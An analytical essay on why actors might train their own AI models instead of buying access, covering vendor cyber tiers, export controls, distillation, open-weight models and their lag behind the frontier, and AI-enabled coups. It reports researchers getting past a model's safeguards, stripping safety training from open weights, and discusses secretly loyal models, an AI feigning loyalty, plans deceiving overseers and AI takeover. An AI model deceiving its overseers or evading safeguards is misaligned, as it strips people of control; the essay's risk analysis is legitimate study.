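OpenAI has two tiers above its public service. Daybreak Blue gives approved security workers general models with looser safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specially for security testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models complied with advanced requests in a test, such as getting around a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, complied with 1.5% of them in its public form and 2% under Daybreak Blue. Removing the classifiers made little difference because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, from the Red tier, complied with 95%. The test, which OpenAI ran itself, measured compliance rather than skill.

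These tiers depend on knowing the customer. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as moving from restricting what its models can do to checking who uses them. Applicants must prove their identity, make legal declarations and accept monitoring. By the end of November 2026, customers generally needed Red to get fewer refusals from Astra, and individuals could not apply for Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model from the same month, required separate approval. OpenAI also warns that making a purchase doesn't guarantee access.

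OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* names some of the organisations that have access to the company's specialised models, including NATO, the European Union's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. OpenAI says JPMorgan Chase uses them too. A billionaire who applies in his own name therefore gets less access than a bank's security team. He could buy a security company and apply through it, but OpenAI would still review the application and monitor the work.

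Many of the people left out have good intentions. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that defenders were meeting high refusal rates from all the leading models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some researchers complain that even Daybreak Blue puts them at a disadvantage, because attackers use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. If they are right about the attackers, those who are refused mostly download an open-weight model instead of training their own.

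An actor whose request is blocked by a vendor can download a free model instead, if that model can do the same task. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then found that weaker models could identify the same ones, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, because the US government had restricted Fable 5 over the Amazon report. The result also covers only fairly routine work. By OpenAI's account, GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and there may be no free model with that level of skill. An attacker who wants it couldn't train such a model on Arcee's $20 million budget either, so he would have to deceive a vendor, steal the weights or wait for a free model to catch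 up.

### When the vendor ends the service

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government applied export controls to it and Mythos 5. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. Even American customers who had broken no rule lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, until 1 July, because of a dispute between Anthropic and the government. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the American use of export controls, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the settlement as a fragile truce.

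An arrangement with a second vendor costs far less than a training run and protects against most interruptions like the Fable 5 suspension. The order named only Anthropic's two newest models, so a firm could have gone back to the older Claude Opus 4.8 or used a rival's product. If the firm lost $1 million for every day without Fable 5, the suspension would have cost it $19 million. That is almost as much as Trinity Large cost, but Trinity Large could not have done Fable 5's work. A second vendor would help less if a government restricted all the leading models at once.

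A vendor can also choose to stop serving a customer. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX, which had just bought the coding company Cursor, that it intended to stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the contract allowed cancellation for a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because other Elon Musk companies had broken them. It gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest in the contract, but no new models in the meantime. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, a similar company that OpenAI was expected to buy, less than five days' notice, according to Windsurf's chief executive.

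OpenAI never carried out its threat to cut off Cursor's access to its models. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new cutoff date. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that on 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement, which includes Astra and stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. By then SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI didn't explain why it changed its mind, and repeats guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX wanted to sell OpenAI computing power.

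An ordinary customer would have had much less bargaining power than SpaceX, which had paid $60 billion for Cursor and owns large data centres. The law may not help such a customer either. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that European rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops supplying them.

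Cursor had already reduced its dependence on vendors by training its own coding model, and in July it had released another model, Grok 4.5, with SpaceX's AI division. For companies with much less usage than Cursor, the risk of losing a vendor is mostly a reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve.

Building also replaces dependence on a model provider with dependence on a chip supplier. Reflection AI, a new laboratory that develops open models, agreed to rent chips from SpaceX for $150 million a month until the end of 2029, or about $6.3 billion in all. Four days of that rent equals Arcee's whole budget. TechBriefly (2026) reports that after the first three months either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. That is only two weeks more than OpenAI gave Cursor. If SpaceX ended the deal, Reflection would still keep any weights it had finished training.

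### When the contract forbids the purpose

Some customers want to buy access to a model and use it to build a competitor. Anthropic and other large developers forbid this, according to vc.ru, a Russian business site relaying The Wall Street Journal, and Anthropic calls the ban standard practice. A laboratory that uses agents running on a rival's model to write its training code may therefore be breaking its contract, depending on what it plans to sell.

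The rule is hard to enforce. Code for training a language model looks much like other machine-learning code, and a builder who distils a stronger model can spread the questions over many accounts. OpenAI says Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had broken OpenAI's terms, and Benzinga reports that his testimony concerned distillation. By the time he testified, xAI had been selling its Grok models for more than two years. OpenAI also says xAI's own terms contain similar restrictions.

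The ban also protects vendors from competition and has little to do with safety. It covers a careful company that wants to sell a safer chatbot, but it may not cover a hedge fund that trains a reckless trading system for its own use, since the fund doesn't sell a competing product.

Such terms rarely prompt anyone to start building, because they affect people who have already decided to build. They mainly change how those people work. A builder who respects the contract, or fears losing his account mid-project, can run his agents on open-weight models instead. DeepSeek's licence for R1, for example, expressly allows distillation. These weaker agents will slow the project, which may discourage some small teams, but a malicious builder is unlikely to stop because of a contract.

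### When the actor wants to own the model

Drexler's argument is about what people want AI to do for them. Someone who wants to be an AI vendor can't get that by buying from another vendor, however good the service is. Selling AI also changes the break-even calculation, because all the tokens customers use then help pay for the training.

Investors will fund even a small chance of building such a business. If a laboratory has a 1% chance of becoming worth $100 billion, that chance is worth $1 billion on average. In 2026 investors put $200 million into Mirendil before it had released a model, and later another $1 billion, though they could have bought AI services instead. Among rich people who consider starting a laboratory, those who go ahead will tend to be the ones who most overestimate its chances of success, and they may also underestimate its dangers.

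An actor may also want to keep secrets from the vendor, such as a trading firm's strategy. Vendors partly solve this problem by offering not to store customers' data, but OpenAI still requires a safety-checking arrangement for customers who use GPT-6 Cyber on those terms. The firm can solve the problem completely by running a downloaded model on its own machines, which requires no pretraining.

Some projects are driven mainly by curiosity rather than money or secrecy, and cheaper access to someone else's model wouldn't satisfy that motive. Liang Wenfeng told the Chinese publication Waves in 2023 that curiosity was the main motive for DeepSeek. He compared the project to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and has people eager to play it.

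Other founders wanted a say in who controls AI and what values it is given. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to be built anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that December. Several of its researchers later left over disagreements that included safety, and founded Anthropic. In April 2023 Musk told Fox News that OpenAI was training its model to be politically correct, and that he would build a truth-seeking alternative. He launched xAI three months later. Founders have an interest in giving noble reasons, and these founders also wanted money and influence. But distrust of the existing laboratories recurs over many years, and it gets worse as their products improve, because more powerful AI at Google, for example, gave its critics more reason to want an alternative.

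Buying more of the service doesn't give a customer control over its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, even the US military gets the company's models only through the cloud, and OpenAI decides on the safeguards. If a buyer that large can't get a model without safeguards, a billionaire probably can't either.

Someone who dislikes a vendor's values can still change a great deal without pretraining a model. An API customer can give the model standing instructions about its tone and opinions, within the vendor's rules, and someone with a downloaded model can retrain it much further. This would be enough for a person who wants a chatbot that shares his politics, but a person who wants to influence the first AGI would need somebody else to publish its weights.

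Builders with these motives are mostly careless. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts on X after xAI had instructed it not to worry about offending politically correct people. xAI removed the instruction and apologised. The owner could change the model's values, but the company evidently hadn't tested for the consequences. The result was mainly embarrassing because Grok is a chatbot, but a similar mistake in an AGI that ran factories or managed money could do much more damage before anyone corrected it.

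### When no vendor would sell it

Buying may fail for people who want help with killing or seizing power. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known case of a rich private group that made its own chemical weapon. It had assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, recruited trained scientists and built a factory for the nerve agent sarin, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. The cult also tried to make biological weapons and failed. Its history shows that a malicious group with money will sometimes build what it can't buy, even when building is difficult. With AI, though, such a group could start from a downloaded model, and would need to pretrain its own only if no available model could be adapted to the task.

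An actor that wants to seize power has a stronger reason to own the model. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a would-be dictator has always needed soldiers to follow his orders and officials to run his government. If enough of them refuse, he fails. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove that obstacle. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) lists three routes to seizing power. Somebody could subvert an existing army that relies on AI, a private group could build its own armed forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his power.

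Davidson and colleagues identify three advantages that would make this possible, and an owner can get each of them much more easily than a customer can:

- **Loyalty.** An owner can train AI systems to obey him even when he breaks the law. A customer's instructions come second to the vendor's rules.
- **Secret loyalty.** An owner can train a model to serve him covertly and then supply it to other people, perhaps including an army. A customer can't alter the copies that others use.
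- **Exclusive access.** An owner can keep his best model to himself and put all his chips to work on one plan. A vendor sells the same model to the customer's opponents.

Davidson and colleagues worry mainly about heads of state and the leaders of top AI projects. A private builder with $20 million could give his model the first advantage, since training for obedience isn't expensive. To get the second, he would need important institutions to adopt a model from an obscure developer. To get the third, he would need a model better than anything on sale, at least for the task, which depends on a breakthrough like the one Byrnes expects. A private army would also need robots or drones, which take factories and a lot of money.

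Competition between vendors makes exclusive access harder to keep. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a tentative note from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, argues that rival projects have to sell their best systems to keep up with one another. If all Western development moved into one project, its leaders could more easily keep the strongest systems for themselves, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to expose a secret loyalty. This supports having several large projects rather than one, but it doesn't show that a hundred small ones would be safer still, because each extra owner might also attempt a coup.

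Someone who tries to seize power with AI is likely to be careless as well as malicious. A commenter on the forum post of *AI-enabled coups* argues that he would have to trust his AI systems to carry out the seizure, and couldn't easily use people to keep those systems under control. He would struggle to get 30 safety engineers to check a model meant for overthrowing the government. A misaligned AI could exploit this lack of oversight. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, a speculative forum post, imagines an AI that pretends to be loyal and makes a pact with a billionaire, since both want to take power before their rivals do. The billionaire would want an AI that really obeys him, but he might not be able to tell whether it does or is only pretending.

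### Which reasons lead to a training run

A reason for not buying matters here only if it survives both of the easier alternatives:

| Why the actor won't buy | Would another vendor do? | Would a downloaded model do? | Who still trains a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor refuses the work | Sometimes | Often, unless the work needs frontier skill | A few malicious builders |
| The vendor may end the service | Usually | Usually, as a reserve | Companies with very heavy use |
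| The contract forbids a competing model | Rarely | Yes, to help with the work | People who had already decided to build |
| He wants to sell AI himself | No | Partly, by adapting it | Many careless builders |
| He wants prestige or a say over AI's values | No | Partly | Some careless builders |
| He wants to cause mass harm | No | Often | Very few malicious builders |
| He wants to seize power | No | Only without exclusive access | Very few malicious builders |

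The largest group of likely builders is ambitious people with legal aims, whom investors are eager to fund. Cheap services do little to deter them. Malicious builders are much rarer, and most could get further with a downloaded model than with one they trained themselves.

An owner's aims can also change after training. A founder might raise money for a medical AI, then find that his laboratory has a system well ahead of everyone else's. He could use it to take power even if he hadn't planned to at the start, and no outside provider could cut off his access.

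## What do open-weight models change?

A malicious builder who downloads a model needs neither a vendor's consent nor a training run. The download costs nothing, and the model may have been close to the frontier a few months earlier. This weakens the claims of both those who expect rich people to buy AI and those who fear private builders. The first group assumes that building an AI is a long, expensive project, and the second often does too. The number of people who could misuse a powerful AI therefore depends less on who can pay for pretraining than on which models a few developers decide to publish.

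### What the weights give

Once a developer releases a model's weights for download, it can't monitor use, block requests, ban users, repair a safeguard that turns out to be weak or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, lists these limits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Anyone who holds the weights can also undo the model's safety training, often easily.

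Some models have little safety training to undo. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot AI's model helped with offensive hacking without refusing in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

The holder can also improve the model. According to Spheron (2026), a company that rents out chips, the Chinese developer Z.ai made GLM-5.3 better than GLM-5.2 through post-training alone, without making it bigger. Anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 therefore already had the product of the expensive pretraining, though not Z.ai's skill at post-training. GLM-5.2 could help with that post-training. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 led all models on PostTrainBench, the test in which agents try to improve base models.

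Law-abiding users like open weights for some of the same reasons. A hospital can keep patients' records on its own machines, and a company can build a product on a model that nobody will replace or discontinue.

But the weights don't include the next version, the newest abilities or the chips to run thousands of copies.

### How far behind the frontier they are

Epoch AI measures how many months open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

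The four-month figure comes from a generous test. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the earlier leader in at least 5% of the resamples. Under this rule, Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 in April 2026, could still count as level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out five months earlier. When the researchers required a strictly higher score, the average gap rose to six months.

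Even six months may understate the gap. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that leading laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that tests can overstate the gap, since testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run them badly.

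AISI tested only hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and placed them in simulated company networks to see how far they could get unaided. One network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July 2026, AISI reported that GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on the short tasks and almost seven months earlier on this network. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and further behind on the network. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed.

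AISI warned against generalising from its results, which cover only one skill and don't show whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The simulated networks also had no defenders watching for intruders.

Later results are mixed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking in October. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both American models were still better at turning vulnerabilities into working attacks. That skill is probably more important for an attacker, and AISI and CAISI also found Kimi K3 far behind on it.

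The newest figures on general ability come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. In June, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) had extended the trend of a similar index and projected that the gap would close on 3 December. Dborin did not believe this projection, because the average gap across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed at just under five months throughout.

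| Measurement | Date | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | January to May 2026 | Best on each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Dborin, average of 18 benchmarks | June 2026 | Best in each month | Just under 5 months |
| AISI, hacking | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, general ability | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
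| Raschka, American open models only | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |

The gap may grow to as much as nine months for Chinese models, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article gives two reasons: the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and American laboratories have made their models harder to copy.

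Even a nine-month gap is much shorter than the wait for someone who insists on pretraining. If training costs fall tenfold each year, a builder with $10 million must wait 1.7 years before he can afford to match a $500 million model. If a company sold an AGI and the present gap held, an open-weight one would follow within a year, before that builder could train his own. But the gap is measured from the day the leading model goes on sale, so a laboratory that kept its AGI private for a year would add that year to everyone else's wait.

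### What it costs to run one

GLM-5.3 has about 743 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 743 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. Spheron charged $38.96 an hour for such a server in late November 2026, or about $28,000 a month. Compressing the model to half a byte per parameter usually lowers its quality slightly, but it then needs four chips and should cost about half as much to run.

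A server running a single copy wastes most of its capacity, because its chips can work on many conversations at once. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on H200* reports 572 tokens a second per chip for a closely related model when each user receives 50 a second. That total includes eight tokens read for each one written, so each chip wrote about 64 tokens a second. At that rate, a server could run about ten copies for the same $28,000 a month as one.

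For thousands of copies, newer chips are a better choice. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on B200* gives almost five times as many tokens per chip, partly because that test used a more compressed model. At that speed a thousand copies, each writing 50 tokens a second, need about 160 chips. Lambda, another company that rents out chips, measured a lower speed for GLM-5.2, which implies about 280. The yearly cost depends on the rent:

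| Copies | B200 chips | At $2.60 per chip-hour | At $5 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 160 to 280 | $4 million to $6 million | $7 million to $12 million |
| 10,000 | 1,600 to 2,800 | $36 million to $64 million | $70 million to $123 million |

The lower rent is the highest of SemiAnalysis's three price tiers. The higher rent is close to what Spheron charged for the older H200, so it may be more realistic for a small customer. Running ten thousand copies takes about as many chips as Arcee used to pretrain Trinity Large, so someone who wants that many AI agents has to find a large cluster and keep paying for it, even though the model was free.

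The strongest open models need more hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up 1.56 terabytes. DigitalOcean says running it takes at least eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, and several servers for serious use. Yotta Labs (2026) cites a recommendation of 64 or more chips. At $5 per chip-hour, 64 chips cost $2.8 million a year.

Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card take a year or less to match the performance of frontier models. Anyone who owns such a card can run these small models without renting computing power.

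People who don't mind a hosting company seeing their requests can pay by the token. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

### Can a developer release a model safely?

A developer could leave dangerous knowledge out of the model in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text after removing documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. A fast filter picked out suspicious documents, and a small language model then judged them more carefully. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

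The researchers tested the filtered models by training them further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods, which act after pretraining. The filtering didn't noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. They were also about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. Filtering works better against some dangers than others. A developer can remove papers about particular viruses, but hacking draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, and no company will remove that from a model it wants people to use.

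Developers can also test how dangerous a model could become before they release it. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 117 billion parameters released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the researchers acted as attackers and trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They gave it practice tasks and a web browser for biology, and security puzzles for hacking.

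The altered model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI was already selling and which was below OpenAI's "High" danger level. It did slightly better than other open models on some biology tests, but not by enough to add much to what people could already download. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original model.

It was a fairly easy case because gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, while Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open-weight model from eleven days earlier, scores 145.8. A company about to release the world's strongest open model couldn't get the same reassurance by comparing it with existing ones. The test also shows only what OpenAI's researchers could achieve with the methods of 2025. People will still have copies of the model when better methods exist, and the progress from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 shows how much later training can add to a model of the same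 size.

Both approaches depend on the developer wanting to prevent misuse. A malicious builder who pretrains his own model would choose the data himself, and a careless one might not run the test.

### Distillation, between buying and building

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, combines buying with building. The builder pays the vendor for a few weeks or months of access. The vendor can then close the builder's account but can't undo the training.

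In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee that month.

The accused companies have said less, but Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that distillation explains their progress. When its R1 paper appeared in *Nature* in 2025, DeepSeek responded to an earlier suspicion that it had trained on OpenAI's answers. It said it had not done so deliberately, but that the web pages it used for pretraining probably contained some text written by OpenAI's models.

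Outsiders can't easily check the complaints, because only Anthropic and OpenAI can see the accounts. Both companies would also gain from restrictions on these rivals. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax but only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, which is too few to explain much of DeepSeek's success, though it may have had other sources.

Almost any private builder who can afford to train a model can also afford distillation on this scale. If the average answer was 2,000 tokens long, 16 million exchanges contain 32 billion tokens, which would cost $800,000 at $25 per million. Those 32 billion tokens are only about 0.2% of the text Arcee used to train Trinity Large, so distilling this much can replace part of post-training but not pretraining. The builder still has to start from a base model, which he will probably download.

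A student model also can't learn from answers that its teacher refuses to give. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on exploits, which would make sense if American vendors had blocked the relevant requests. Someone can therefore distil most of what a model needs for ordinary business, but not the answers that matter most for using it as a weapon.

Vendors are trying to make distillation even harder by hiding their models' reasoning, and Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026. If open models now fall further behind, that would suggest distillation had helped them keep up, but the chip shortage would also widen the gap.

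### Is a release worse than what people already have?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, which is the harm people could do with the model beyond what they could already do without it, after allowing for existing defences. Showing that a model can explain how to write a fraudulent email reveals little about this risk if a search engine would do as well. The paper found that most research on the dangers of open models had not made this comparison.

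On this view, releasing a model can even reduce harm, because defenders use it too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. He has a commercial interest in this argument because his company distributes open models, but GLM-5.2 did help in this case.

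Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can replace its systems. Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 in October supports him. Mozilla publishes fixes for its Firefox browser before they reach users, who are still exposed to the flaws in the meantime. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

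The marginal-risk argument has a weakness when many companies use it in turn. Suppose that with each new release, 10% more people could carry out a certain attack. Each company can truthfully say that it adds little to what is already available, but after 12 releases, more than three times as many people could carry out the attack. To avoid this, companies would have to compare each release with a fixed starting point, or with a world in which none of them releases such models.

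Developers also can't correct a mistake once they have released a model's weights. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone discovers a dangerous ability after the release. If the model is available only through an API and the vendor needs ten days to block the ability, the public is exposed for half a day on average (5% of ten days). If the model is open and the ability remains useful to attackers for three years, the average is 55 days, or about 110 times as long. The advantage of API access is smaller if the vendor is slow to notice the ability or people can easily get around the block, but the vendor would have to be very bad at both detecting and blocking it to lose the advantage entirely.

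The marginal-risk argument is convincing for a model that is well behind others already available, as gpt-oss-120b was. It is much weaker for the first open model with a new and dangerous ability, of which an open-weight AGI would be the extreme case. There would be no similar model to compare it with, and the release could not be undone.

### Will companies keep releasing their models?

Kembery argued in 2024 that giving away a frontier model that might cost billions to train would be financial suicide. So far, the companies that release the weights of their best models have mostly been followers, which use the releases to win users and push down the leaders' prices. A company that catches up has more to lose by giving its model away. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the work that brought Anthropic more than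 $65 billion in annualised revenue. A developer whose model can earn that much may prefer to sell it.

Some developers have already become more cautious. Meta released Llama openly but sells Muse Spark through an API, and Alibaba offers its larger Qwen 4 model only through an API. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners. It published the weights on 28 August 2026, about two weeks after Axios reported this, under its own terms instead of the permissive licence it had used for GLM-5.2. A licence won't stop somebody planning an attack, though it may restrain a company that could be sued.

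Others are still releasing strong models. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Moonshot and the French company Mistral published new weights in the same week of November, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Small American companies are trying too, though Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* reports that some have very little money because few venture capitalists are interested.

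The supply of open models depends on whichever capable company is most willing to publish, so it can continue even if many others stop. If Moonshot had never released Kimi K3.1 Pro, people could still have downloaded Ergo, which is about three months further behind the frontier. Nearly all the capable developers would have to stop publishing before open models fell years further behind. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly doesn't cover open ones, so it gives developers little reason to stop.

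Developers of open-weight models might all stop publishing weights once they reach AGI, because an AGI would be worth far more to its owner than a chatbot and more dangerous to give away. Anyone who wanted an AGI outside a vendor's control would then have to steal or train one. Someone training one could start from the last published open model, which would cost less than pretraining from scratch, but would have to find the remaining improvements on their own.

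## Would a small group's AGI be dangerous if stronger systems already existed?

A small group that downloads an AGI, or waits until it can afford to train one, will probably have it months or years after a large laboratory does. The laboratory should have a stronger system by then. If defenders can use stronger systems to block harm from the group's AGI, one more dangerous AGI may not matter much. If they can't, the group's delay does little to reduce the danger.

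### A head start for defenders

Pilz and colleagues expect the largest spenders on compute to usually discover dangerous abilities first, because these abilities mostly appear in the strongest general-purpose models. Smaller groups reach them later, as training gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues call the time in between a critical period, when the leader can warn governments and build defences. For example, if a laboratory's model learns to break into a common type of server, the laboratory can use it to find and repair the weaknesses before anyone else has a comparable model. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried something similar by giving selected defenders access to hacking abilities that their public models lack.

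Leaders can waste this period or never get it. Developers sometimes don't discover what a model can do until the public is using it. An AI that guards a power grid needs access to the grid's network, and perhaps permission to act without human approval. One that protects people from manipulation may have to read their private messages. Companies may not build such defences unless a government pays for them. Pilz and colleagues also point out that leaders who slow down to make their models safe will lose some of their lead to followers who don't.

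Some dangerous abilities might appear first outside the largest laboratories. Pilz and colleagues report that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. That is roughly 13,000 times less than Trinity Large took. They warn that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. A small group could train a tool with that much compute before any large laboratory had thought to prepare for it, though the tool would be far from an AGI.

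Drexler also expected defenders to have a head start, but for a different reason. He thought AI services with superhuman abilities would arrive before AGI agents that pursue their own goals. People could use those services to strengthen their defences against later dangerous agents while no hostile AGI was working against them, which he called unopposed preparation.

### Wei Dai's objection

In 2019 the computer engineer Wei Dai, replying to AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's summary of Drexler's report, questioned whether this unopposed period would happen. Dai argued that as soon as powerful services existed, somebody could connect a few of them into an AGI or use them to design one. The AGI would then arrive at nearly the same time as the services that were supposed to prepare for it. Drexler had argued that nobody would have a compelling reason to build such an agent, but Dai thought the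 chance to take over the world before the defences were ready might be reason enough.

Shah, answering on Drexler's behalf, said an AGI might not be much more capable than the services it competed with, so building one quickly wouldn't let anyone take over. It might also be harder to build than Dai supposed, because existing training methods produced systems that pursue a goal only over a limited time. Shah argued that if one service spends an hour writing a plan and another carries out the next step, neither is working towards a long-term aim of its own.

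Dai replied that the plan could still be dangerous. A planner told to cure cancer might propose something that kills everyone, along with ways to deceive the people who would object. A person could read the plan and reject it, but someone racing to build an AGI might skip that review to save time. Shah conceded that he had put his point wrongly and that the plan could contain dangerous aims even if the services had none, though he still thought people could spot them more easily there. He agreed that Drexler's case wasn't strong enough to convince everyone.

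Dai was right that services are easy to turn into agents, and vendors now sell such agents. Drexler wrote in 2023 that, judging by language models, general agents might be easier to achieve than he had thought.

But the argument from Pilz and colleagues requires only a delay between the leader's system and everyone else's, whether or not services come before agents. Even open-weight models have trailed the leading models by at least a few months. That is enough time to patch a web browser, but not to replace a hospital's old computers or build a vaccine factory.

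### Yudkowsky's careless follower

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He expected that two years after the leading actor could destroy the world with an AGI, five others would be able to as well, and that weaker and weaker actors would follow. A leader who declined to build a dangerous system, or built only a weak and harmless one, would therefore delay the danger only briefly. His examples of careless followers were Facebook's AI laboratory, six months later, and an open-source group, a year later.

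Yudkowsky concluded that a careful leader has to use its AGI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, which he calls a pivotal act. To show how much power this would take, he gave the example of an AGI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he didn't recommend this. Any AI powerful enough to do this could also kill everyone if its builders had made a mistake. The leader would therefore have to make a very powerful system safe before the first careless follower built a dangerous one.

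Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, accepts much of the list in his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thinks humanity would have very little chance of staying in control if someone ran incredibly powerful unaligned AI on a server farm. He also agrees that persuading everyone not to build powerful AI is a difficult policy problem.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what the world will be like when an AI can first overpower people. Christiano expects AI to improve gradually, with each system only slightly better than the last. He thinks that by the time an AI could overpower people with advanced nanotechnology, slightly weaker AIs would already have transformed scientific research, unless they had killed everyone in a more ordinary way. He doubts that those earlier systems would hide what they could do, because developers constantly train AI to produce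 impressive results. Yudkowsky used to think that real AI would probably come from a small group instead of a large industry, and Christiano counts that view against Yudkowsky's record.

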